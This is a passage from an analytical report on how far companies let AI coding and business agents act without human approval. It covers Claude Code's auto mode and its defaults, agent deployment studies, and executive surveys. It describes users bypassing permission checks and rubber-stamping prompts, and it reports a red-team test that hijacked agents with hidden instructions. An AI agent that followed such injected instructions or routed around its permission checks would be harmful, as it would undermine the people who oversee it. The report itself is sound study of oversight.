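Users chose their own mode, so the difference may be real or may come from other differences between the two groups. People who picked the automated check may have been more experienced, or worked on projects where less could go wrong. Some people in manual mode also had broad allow-rules, so a harmful command might have run without a prompt. The 6.3% would then reflect manual mode as people set it up, not what happens when someone reads every request.

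The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Its safety systems might, for example, flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 100,000 sessions with the automated check because those run longer.

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
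| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious harm | 6.3 | 7.2 |

In this example, the automated check has a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but slightly more harmful sessions overall. The numbers of flagged sessions are invented, and the real ones could just as easily widen the gap in the check's favour. To compare the modes reliably, Anthropic would have to assign users to them at random and estimate the harm across all their sessions, including unflagged ones.

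Its productivity claim has the same problem. On business plans, users of the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes for review, but this may be because the most productive developers adopted it sooner.

### How vendors changed the defaults

Users who never change their settings get the vendor's default level of autonomy. Anthropic changed its default several times in 2026. It first offered the automated check, which it calls auto mode, as an option in March. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days and a setting that let administrators disable auto mode.

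*Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a smaller change, released on July 1, that gave users 60 seconds to respond when the agent asked for input. After that, the agent could carry on without them. This resembles the veto step on the older automation scales. Alders, a developer, calls the change a "misfeature".

| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode became the default |
|---|---|
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
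| By September 28 | New Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| No date given | Other Claude apps on the Enterprise plan, after an email to administrators |

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the August change on the day it took effect. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in then, which gave their administrators time to review it. According to Anthropic's current manual, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described that version's default on September 28.

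On October 22, Anthropic announced a separate timetable for Enterprise customers' other Claude apps. The *Release notes* for those apps list no Enterprise change between then and November 30. But they also omit the October change for the smaller plans, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that no Enterprise change occurred.

Organisations can still keep manual approval, because administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode. Users who have already chosen another default keep it. Manual mode also remains the default for scripted runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But companies can respond to the change only if they know about it, and Ganglani (2026) claims in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, an engineer's blog post from late November, that almost nobody noticed the wider default. The post offers no survey to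 support this.

Auto mode is a form of bounded autonomy. Its automated check blocks live deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and merges of code that no human has approved, unless the user has clearly authorised the specific action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. A company can also require a person's approval for particular commands.

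The new default widens the agent's autonomy for some users and narrows it for others. A user who had been reading every prompt now has less control. But auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, so a user who had let the agent run any Python program gains a check on those programs. Someone who switches from bypass mode also gains a check.

According to Anthropic's manual, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. In February, Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to make them. Users may therefore lose some chances to steer the agent, as well as the routine approval prompts. The February figures on how often it stops to ask may also no longer hold.

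OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers similar choices, including an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Anthropic compared the two companies' modes in its August announcement but did not say which one a new Codex session starts in. It also reported a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Even in bypass mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the difference between the companies' results came from the models rather than the automated check. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

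Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows a similar pattern of defaults. It can run code and work with files, and Anthropic has been merging it with ordinary Claude chat. Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience* says the merged version would turn on by default for Team organisations on December 1, 2026, unless an owner chose to keep it off. From February 2027, owners can no longer keep the old version. The merged version has been available on the Enterprise plan since October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026).

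This default mainly changes access. A chat that once only answered questions can now move into a cloud environment, carry out a longer task and return the result for review. Owners can separately block connections to other software or require approval for them. If an organisation keeps those approvals, its staff get a more capable agent, but the agent may have no more permission than before.

### From coders' settings to company policy

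Claude Code users are a poor sample of the people who will supervise agents at work. A later Anthropic usage study found that they use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, so they get far more practice than a finance manager who approves a few payments a day. They can also run a program to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. Anthropic warns that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

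A developer who bypasses permission checks on a personal project risks mainly their own files, while an employee who does so at work may put customers' data at risk, and the company is responsible for the outcome. Anthropic's published rates for approvals, allow-rules and bypassed sessions combine hobbyists with employees of large firms, so they can't show how many companies allow bypass mode or how many have tried to ban it.

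The records are better evidence of how a company's policy is likely to work in practice. The 97% approval rate and the spread of broad allow-rules suggest that if a company requires developers to approve every command, many will stop reading the prompts or find a way to avoid them. Administrators can prevent some of this by controlling the settings centrally, but they can't make developers read the prompts.

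The records support forecasts that autonomy will widen steadily in one area, frequent coding commands whose effects are mostly reversible. They give much less support to forecasts that companies will remove human review. Experienced users still interrupt agents, people often reject plans, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The API records are closer to enterprise use because businesses build their own agents on the API. But in February no field outside software accounted for more than a few per cent of calls, so these records contain too little data to show what companies will allow in customer service or finance.

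## Studies of teams that build and run agents

Usage records mostly cover individuals writing code. To learn how an insurer or a bank limits its agents, researchers have to ask the teams that build them or get access to the company's own data. Executives also answer surveys about this, but the builders are more likely to know what the agents do.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and ran an online survey of people who build agents, between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 valid responses, but the main results cover only the 86 about agents in live use or a pilot. Most of the researchers work at universities, but some work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the funders include Google, Amazon and SAP.

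### How far deployed agents ran alone

| Survey result | Share | Number who answered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before it needs user input | 68% | 60 | 56% to 79% |
| The agent runs at most 4 steps | 47% | 60 | 35% to 59% |
| People check the quality of outputs | 74% | 31 | 57% to 86% |
| Another AI model checks the quality of outputs | 52% | 31 | 35% to 68% |

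Pan and colleagues show their confidence intervals only as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from a standard formula (Wilson's) applied to each share and sample size, and account only for sampling error.

Neither headline figure measures how often a person approves an agent's actions. The first question asked how many steps an agent could run "until user input is required". A chatbot that looks up three documents, answers and waits for the next question would count as stopping within ten steps, even though nobody approved anything. The "user" could also be another program, as it was for 8% of the systems. Steps also have no fixed size, so a refund agent could pay out $10,000 in a single step.

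The 74% comes from a question about which methods gave the team confidence in the quality of the agent's outputs. Respondents could choose several methods, and the human ones included expert review, crowdsourced ratings and attempts to make the agent fail. A shop that let its refund agent pay every claim on its own, but had someone read a sample each month, would count toward the 74%.

Pan and colleagues tell readers to use their findings as qualitative evidence, "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates for this limited period". They recruited largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and some companies' policies barred their teams from being interviewed. The survey questions were all optional, so only 31 of the 86 answered the question about quality checks. People who attend such events may also build more ambitious agents than most. If so, the typical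 company set tighter limits than the study found.

### Why teams set tight limits

The interviews give better evidence of teams' reasons. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had fixed the sequence of work in advance. One AI agent used in insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each part by itself but can't choose a different goal. Teams said fixed workflows made agents easier to control and easier for experts to oversee. Many had adapted a business process whose steps were already set. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked on a code migration in a sealed test environment, and automated tests ran before any change reached the live system.

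Teams often released agents to their own colleagues first, because mistakes there were less serious and someone nearby could step in. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. Starting with colleagues is a crude form of staged autonomy, in which the company expands an agent's user base before its permissions.

Experts usually made the final decision because teams had no quick way to tell whether an output was right. Teams can check a coding agent's work by compiling it and running tests, but an insurance agent's mistake may show up much later, as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. In one case, the agent recommended fixes for faults in live systems and engineers carried them out. Some teams had a second model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and checked a random sample of the rest, much as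 the theories of limited review capacity recommend. Six teams went further and limited their agents to read-only access.

Teams could also easily keep a checkpoint where the agent waits for a person, because most of the agents didn't have to respond quickly. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 in the interviews could work in the background. They were replacing work that might otherwise take a person hours. This reasoning doesn't apply to phone calls, where two of the interviewed teams were struggling to make their agents answer fast enough.

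When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, they found more agents that ran for tens of steps or had no limit. They infer that teams tighten limits as they approach deployment. But the survey compared different systems at one point in time, so the difference may instead arise because the most autonomous prototypes were never deployed.

### What the products allowed

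Software that lets agents work with little human involvement was available by the end of 2025, so a lack of it doesn't explain the limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of December 31, 2025, using the five user roles that Feng and colleagues had proposed. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. On these platforms, a person makes most of the choices while designing the agent, but the live agent often runs at level 3, 4 or 5. On six of the 30 products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, an event such as a new email could start an agent, which then worked without human involvement until it finished.

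Defaults could be stricter than that. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions unless the customer changes the setting, though agents that start automatically can run without approval. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent software, so they could set any limit they liked.

The index also found no documented way to stop four products that run autonomously, and some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company on such a platform that wanted to demote one agent after an incident might have had to shut down the others too.

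Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test how the products behaved. They also rated the most capable version a customer could readily set up. The index therefore shows how much autonomy companies could have given their agents, but not how much they actually gave them.

### Four grounds for trusting an agent

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, asked how organisations come to trust AI. In March and April 2026, they interviewed 18 senior practitioners from industries including telecoms, defence, banking and government. The interviews covered AI that helps write software as well as AI built into products, so only some of them concern agents. The researchers used Claude to help summarise the interviews and have consulting ties to some of these industries. They found four kinds of trust, and many organisations relied on more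 than one.

| Kind of trust | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Measured results in use | A firm that plans airline crews' schedules keeps measuring outcomes |
| Engineering | Careful design and staged tests | A consultant on underwater vehicles splits a "one-button" mission into some 250 parts and takes each one seriously |
| Statistical | Results that stay within an accepted margin of error | A defence architect would let agents retry until an answer is close enough |
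| Containment | Surrounding software that limits what the model can see or do | A government platform never shows the model real personal data |

The kind of trust affects what evidence would persuade a company to widen an agent's permissions. Operational trust depends on results that arrive quickly, so it suits refunds better than insurance decisions. Under containment, a company may widen permissions because it has built a better barrier, even if the model is no more accurate.

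The underwater consultant also described a failure that followed when engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch.

Bosch and colleagues use such cases to propose an "alignment hypothesis", that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its checks on correctness, control of data, technical barriers and human oversight can support. More authority than that creates risks the organisation can't manage, and less leaves it with protection it doesn't need. A retail bank in the study comes close to having more protection than it needs. It requires a person in the loop for every AI system, even though its AI only assists people, and its engineering lead accepted the slowdown in exchange for lower risk.

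The hypothesis is sensible, but nobody has tested it, and as stated it would be hard to refute. The right match depends on which kind of trust an organisation relies on, and there is no agreed measure of a mismatch, so after any accident an observer could conclude that the agent had too much authority. Bosch and colleagues suggest that future work compare mismatch with incident rates. A fair test would score organisations for mismatch first and then see which had more incidents.

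### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied records from a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

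| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Before the goal, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, the company had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes without human review had grown ninefold. Late in the period, the company also began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

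Quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

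The developers chose when to start using AI, so its exact effect on output is uncertain. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using the tools increased output about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, which makes it a favourable case.

Other studies suggest the pressure on reviewers is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Human review has declined less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap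 disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

Developers also keep some control over automated reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of developers used AI to draft review comments with a person involved, depending on the task, while 13% to 23% let it comment autonomously.

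### Reliability, accountability or reviewers' time

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which much more capable models have since replaced. The ten-step figure is probably out of date if the teams limited their agents because the models made too many mistakes, but it may have changed little if they did so because someone had to be accountable for the result.

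Reliability appeared to be the reason. When asked which group of issues mattered most for development and deployment, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability. Another 17% chose compliance and user trust, and 3% chose transparency and governance, which includes accountability. But only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person. Most respondents were also engineers, who may treat a legal requirement as a fixed part of the job rather than a problem to rank, and someone in another role, such as a claims manager, might have answered differently.

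"Reliability" also covered problems that a better model doesn't solve. In at least seven of the 20 cases, the team relied on experts because it didn't yet have adequate tests. An insurer with a more accurate agent would still wait just as long to find out whether a particular decision was right. At least five teams had to work around old systems and existing security or compliance rules. Better models should help most with the errors that increased as tasks became more complex, which occurred in at least five cases. But a new model may also break a workflow that the team built around the old one, so some teams kept older models running.

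Accountability set the limit on agents' autonomy in two of the organisations Bosch and colleagues studied. The defence architect said national law, not the technology, kept a person responsible for lethal decisions. At the bank, company policy required human involvement. Better benchmark scores would not loosen either rule, but both could change quickly. The architect expected the law to change rapidly in a war, and the bank could rewrite its own policy.

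He and colleagues say the software company shifted towards automated review because there was more code than people had time to read. Neither accountability nor better models explains the shift well. The company was just as accountable for its code in April 2026 as in June 2025, yet the share that people reviewed fell by 21 percentage points. Better models can't explain how the shift began, because automated review overtook human review soon after the goal was set, and Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that users regarded as a big advance, didn't come out until November. A company can therefore remove a checkpoint without ever deciding that its agents have earned more autonomy, at least where tests catch many errors and most changes are easy to undo.

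Expert sign-off on insurance claims will probably outlast step limits on coding agents, because feedback on claims is slow and mistakes can create liability. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could show whether teams that switched to a better model also let their agents run longer. If teams limited those agents to ten steps because of model errors, many of the limits should have risen by now.

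## What surveys of executives and IT leaders show

Surveys of executives cover many more companies than interviews with engineering teams, but their results look contradictory. In mid-2025, only 15% of IT leaders in one survey were considering, testing or using agents that need no human oversight. In another, reported in November 2026, more than half of business managers said the AI on their teams could act without routine review. Companies may have become more willing to let AI act without review, but the surveys also asked very different questions.

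### Gartner's 75% and 15%

In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software ("IT application leaders") at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Three-quarters had deployed some form of AI agent or were piloting or deploying one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as goal-driven tools that do not require human oversight.

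The 75% excludes companies that were only considering agents, but the 15% includes companies that were only considering fully autonomous ones. The share that had a fully autonomous agent in use must therefore have been below 15%, perhaps far below. The definition of full autonomy is also strict. It would exclude a refund agent with a $500 limit and an escalation rule, even if the agent settled 90% of claims without human involvement. The survey is therefore good evidence that full autonomy was rare in mid-2025, but it doesn't show how much work companies let agents do alone.

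Respondents had little confidence in the safeguards. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to protect them from hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), and 74% saw agents as a new way for attackers to get in. 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures for agents. Gartner's May 2026 forecast about demotions also cited a 13% governance figure. If that figure comes from this survey, it was a year old by then, and it leaves out everyone who agreed less strongly.

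Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found similar caution in a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders. AWS and Workato, an automation company, sponsored the survey. According to Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes. A company in the first group might still give its agents bounded autonomy, letting them do those routine tasks with no human checkpoint.

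### KPMG's quarterly US survey

The longest series comes from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that does a quarterly survey of US executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. A dash in the table means KPMG's summary for that quarter has no figure.

| Wave | Respondents | Have deployed agents | Will require human oversight | Validate outputs but not each action | Ban autonomous decisions in high-risk uses |
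|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Not stated | 33% | 45% | 25% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 130 | 42% | 61% | 42% | – |
| Q4 2025 | 130 | 26% | – | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 237 | 54% | – | 57% or 63% | 43% |
| Q2 2026 | 204 | 53% | – | 52% | – |
| Q3 2026 | Not stated | 62% | – | – | 49% |

#### Deployment

Reported deployment of AI agents fell from 42% to 26% at the end of 2025. KPMG said in *AI at Scale* (2026) that the drop did not reflect what it saw among leading enterprises, and suggested that executives had become stricter about what counts as an agent.

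A change in who answered could also have contributed. KPMG gives a sample of 130 for that wave, but the data tables under its announcement total 305 respondents. The share of leaders who expect agents to take the lead on some projects is 44% in the announcement and 46% in the table. KPMG also surveyed more than 100 executives in each of three industries that quarter, which may be where the 305 came from.

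The share of respondents who expected people to primarily manage and direct agents over the next two to three years moved even more, from 76% in Q3 2025 to 27% in the Q4 table and back up to 57% in Q1 2026. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026) presents the initial drop as a major shift in perception. A change in the mix of respondents seems at least as likely an explanation as executives changing their minds twice in six months.

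The latest deployment figure is also ambiguous. KPMG first describes the 62% as executives who report deploying agents, up from 53%, but later on the same page as organisations "building, testing, or deploying" them. The first description fits the earlier figures better. In Q2 2026, 53% of companies had deployed agents and another 35% were piloting them, so if the new figure included tests, it would have fallen steeply from about 88%.

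Even the narrower description covers three groups of companies. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports that the 53% consisted of 29% scaling agents across functions, 18% orchestrating several agents across workflows and 6% developing or implementing multi-agent systems. By Q3, the last group had grown to 25%. If KPMG still adds up the same three groups, the other two together shrank from 47% to 37%, and the whole increase in the total came from companies that might not have finished building their systems.

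#### Human oversight

The figures for required oversight and output validation come from a single question that KPMG (2025) asked in Q1 2025, about which risk measures an organisation "is putting in place" for agents over the next 6 to 12 months. The answers mix current practice with plans, but most respondents must have been describing plans, because only 11% of companies had deployed agents at that point.

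The oversight option in the June edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) is also awkwardly worded because it combines a feeling with a policy. It covers leaders who are "not yet comfortable with autonomous agents" and will require a human in the loop. An insurer that trusts its agent but keeps a person's approval for legal reasons would have no accurate way to answer.

In the September edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), four measures had risen by almost the same amount in one quarter:

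- required human oversight, from 45% to 61%
- validation of outputs but not each action, from 25% to 42%
- no access to sensitive data without human oversight, from 45% to 63%
- agents from trusted technology providers, from 55% to 74%

KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reports a sample of 130 executives for that wave. Companies may have become more careful in general as they put more agents to work. But choosing a trusted supplier has little to do with checking an agent's output, so it is odd that both spread at the same rate. The September respondents may just have ticked more boxes, averaging 2.4 of these four compared with 1.7 in June.

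KPMG published two different figures on validation for Q1 2026. Its press release, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), reports that 63% of organisations require human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. The slides for the same survey, *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), report that in 57% of organisations a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". The release also gives a higher figure for trusted providers, 47% compared with 44% in the slides. The two documents may count different groups of respondents, but KPMG doesn't explain the differences.

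On either figure, output validation became much more common over the year, but whether agents gained or lost autonomy as a result is less clear. KPMG's figure would rise if a company stopped approving every action and checked only the results, which gives agents more autonomy, or if a company that had checked nothing began checking results, which gives them less. An output check may also come too late to act as a checkpoint. For example, a refund agent could pay the customer and send a confirmation before a supervisor reads its summary of the case.

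#### Bans on autonomous decisions

A company that bans autonomous decisions in high-risk uses presumably allows them in other uses, or expects to. A rise from 43% to 49% would therefore fit the forecast of bounded autonomy without contradicting the forecast that companies will keep widening what agents may do outside high-risk uses.

The evidence for a rise is weak, though. One version of the Q1 2026 slides gives 43% for bans alone. Another version, also titled KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), gives only a 44% figure for a line that combines bans with trusted providers. The wording also changed, from ways of managing risk over the next 6 to 12 months to high-risk scenarios that companies "have defined".

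In Q2 2026, 33% of respondents said people at their company override AI outputs case by case, without formal criteria. This partly supports Reavis's estimate that most organisations set agents' autonomy informally, although overriding an output is a different decision from setting a permission.

#### The global series

KPMG began a separate global survey in Q1 2026, with 2,110 respondents in 20 countries, and it includes the US answers. In that quarter, 32% of companies worldwide were deploying and scaling agents and 27% were orchestrating several of them, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026). The US figures were 40% and 9%. Comparing one quarter's US figure with the next quarter's global figure could therefore suggest a trend that didn't exist.

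In the next global wave, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), nearly half of business leaders said they had scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits, as Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports. Cutbacks to save money, like projects cancelled over cost, are weak evidence that companies are reducing agents' autonomy.

### How much of a change could be chance

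Suppose a company surveys *n* executives at random and a share *p* of them say yes. The standard error, which measures how far the sample's share typically falls from the true one, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 respondents and a share of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or roughly 7 points either way.

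A change between two waves is less certain than either figure, because both contain errors. Its standard error is

√(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

With 200 respondents in each wave and shares near 50%, the standard error of the change between waves is 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 9.8 points (1.96 × 5). A change of less than about 10 points could therefore be due to chance, even if both samples were random.

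The next table applies this formula to KPMG's US series. The sample sizes for Q2 2025 (130) and Q3 2026 (200) are assumptions, because KPMG's summaries of those waves omit the sample size.

| Measure | Change | Points | 95% margin | Beyond the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, Q3 to Q4 2025 | 42% to 26% | −16 | 11 | Yes |
| Deployment, Q4 2025 to Q1 2026 | 26% to 54% | +28 | 10 | Yes |
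| Deployment, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 53% to 62% | +9 | 10 | No |
| Output validation, Q2 to Q3 2025 | 25% to 42% | +17 | 11 | Yes |
| Output validation, Q1 to Q2 2026, from the slides | 57% to 52% | −5 | 9 | No |
| Output validation, Q1 to Q2 2026, from the press release | 63% to 52% | −11 | 9 | Yes |
| High-risk bans, Q1 to Q3 2026 | 43% to 49% | +6 | 9 | No |

Compared with the press release's Q1 2026 figure for output validation, the 52% suggests that companies had begun to drop human validation, but it shows no clear change from the figure in the Q1 slides. The slides are the better baseline because the 52% comes from the next set of slides and has the same wording.

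KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) sensibly described deployment of 53% as "on par" with 55% the quarter before (KPMG's earlier release had rounded that figure to 54%). A quarter later, KPMG presented the nine-point rise to 62% as a sign of growing confidence, although chance could explain that change too.

A change larger than the margin of error may not be real either. A report that compares 40 unchanged measures with the previous quarter would show about two such changes by chance, on average. The margin also covers only random error, and KPMG doesn't describe its samples as random. In its industry surveys for Q1 2026, 80% of technology companies had deployed agents, compared with 39% of asset managers and private equity firms. If technology companies replaced asset managers and private equity firms in a tenth of the main sample,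 the overall deployment figure would rise by about four points even if no company had changed what it did.

Detecting small changes would take much larger samples. For a five-point change to exceed the margin, each wave would need about 770 respondents.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

The sharpest apparent retreat from agent autonomy is in surveys that the technology publication VentureBeat runs among its readers and panel members. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results for companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at these companies either let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were working to allow this within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

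August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. If July's sample was a similar size, the margin of error for the change between the two surveys is about 12 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point fall.

But the respondents selected themselves, and VentureBeat surveyed a separate group each month. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so some of the August respondents probably worked at a different kind of company.

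Plumb checked one difference between the groups. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were more permissive than the others in July, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

July may also have been an unusually high month. In VentureBeat's June wave, which Machine Learning Times republished, two-thirds of companies already allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. The fall from June to August is only about 11 points, which could be chance. But the June figure may include companies without autonomous agents, in which case the comparable August figure would be 47% and the fall would again be about 20 points.

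Companies have reason to be wary of relying on automated tests. In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that, within the previous year, at least one agent or AI feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that customers saw. The survey doesn't show that these failures changed any company's policy.

The fall could also have happened without any company taking permissions away from agents. The 56% in August consists of 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes and 24% that were working towards them. If companies in the second group dropped their plans, the total would fall without any change in what agents could do. Even the companies in the 32% skipped review only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

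### Bigger samples and broader questions

McKinsey's annual survey measures how widely companies use agents, not what they permit agents to do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

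*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The survey covered five categories of AI. Depending on the category, 54% to 59% of respondents said the systems their teams used could either act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval.

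A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of less than two points, but the question combines bounded autonomy with something close to full autonomy, and it covers much more than agents. One category is robotic process automation, which uses scripted bots to repeat fixed steps. Companies usually build these bots to run unattended, yet managers rated them no more autonomous than predictive analytics, at 56% each. Many respondents may have given a general impression of their team's AI instead of considering what each system was allowed to do.

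EY, another accounting and consulting firm, also runs a regular survey. Its summary of the latest wave, *Is the greatest AI risk moving too slow or too fast?* (2026), lists the subjects as governance, model strategy, costs, investment and whether to build or buy, but not how much agents may do alone.

### One agent, several answers

An IT chief could truthfully give survey answers that support opposite headlines. For example, a company might have an IT helpdesk agent much like the one at Dayos. The agent resets passwords on its own, needs an engineer's approval for repairs, and is not allowed to make security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of its closed tickets.

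| Survey | What it counts | Does this company count? |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Interest in agents that need no human oversight | Not because of this agent |
| Pogorelec | AI that can act within defined rules without routine review | Yes, because of password resets |
| KPMG | High-risk uses where agents may not decide alone | Yes, because of security changes |
| KPMG | A person validates outputs but not each action | Perhaps, if checking a sample is enough |

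The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents to a vendor's survey from October 2026 plan to pursue autonomous IT and 77% require human approval. If the two percentages cover the same respondents, at least 67% gave both answers. The helpdesk company could give both if it requires approval for repairs today and plans to automate the simplest ones next year.

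### Who answers and who pays

In VentureBeat's July survey, 88% of purchasing decision-makers said their company allowed unreviewed changes or was working towards them, compared with 75% of all respondents. By August the gap had narrowed, to 61% against 56%. Senior people may overestimate how much autonomy their companies allow, or they may know about plans that others haven't heard of.

Technical staff describe a more cautious workplace. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. Use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year, but most organisations still limited their autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about agents' accuracy and security. Stack Overflow didn't ask the same companies VentureBeat's question,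 so the results can't show how much of the contrast comes from seniority.

Executives could also overestimate human oversight, because they know what the policy requires but may not know whether anyone follows it. In Anthropic's usage records, people approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. An executive whose employees work this way could sincerely report that a person approves everything. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of managers believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable.

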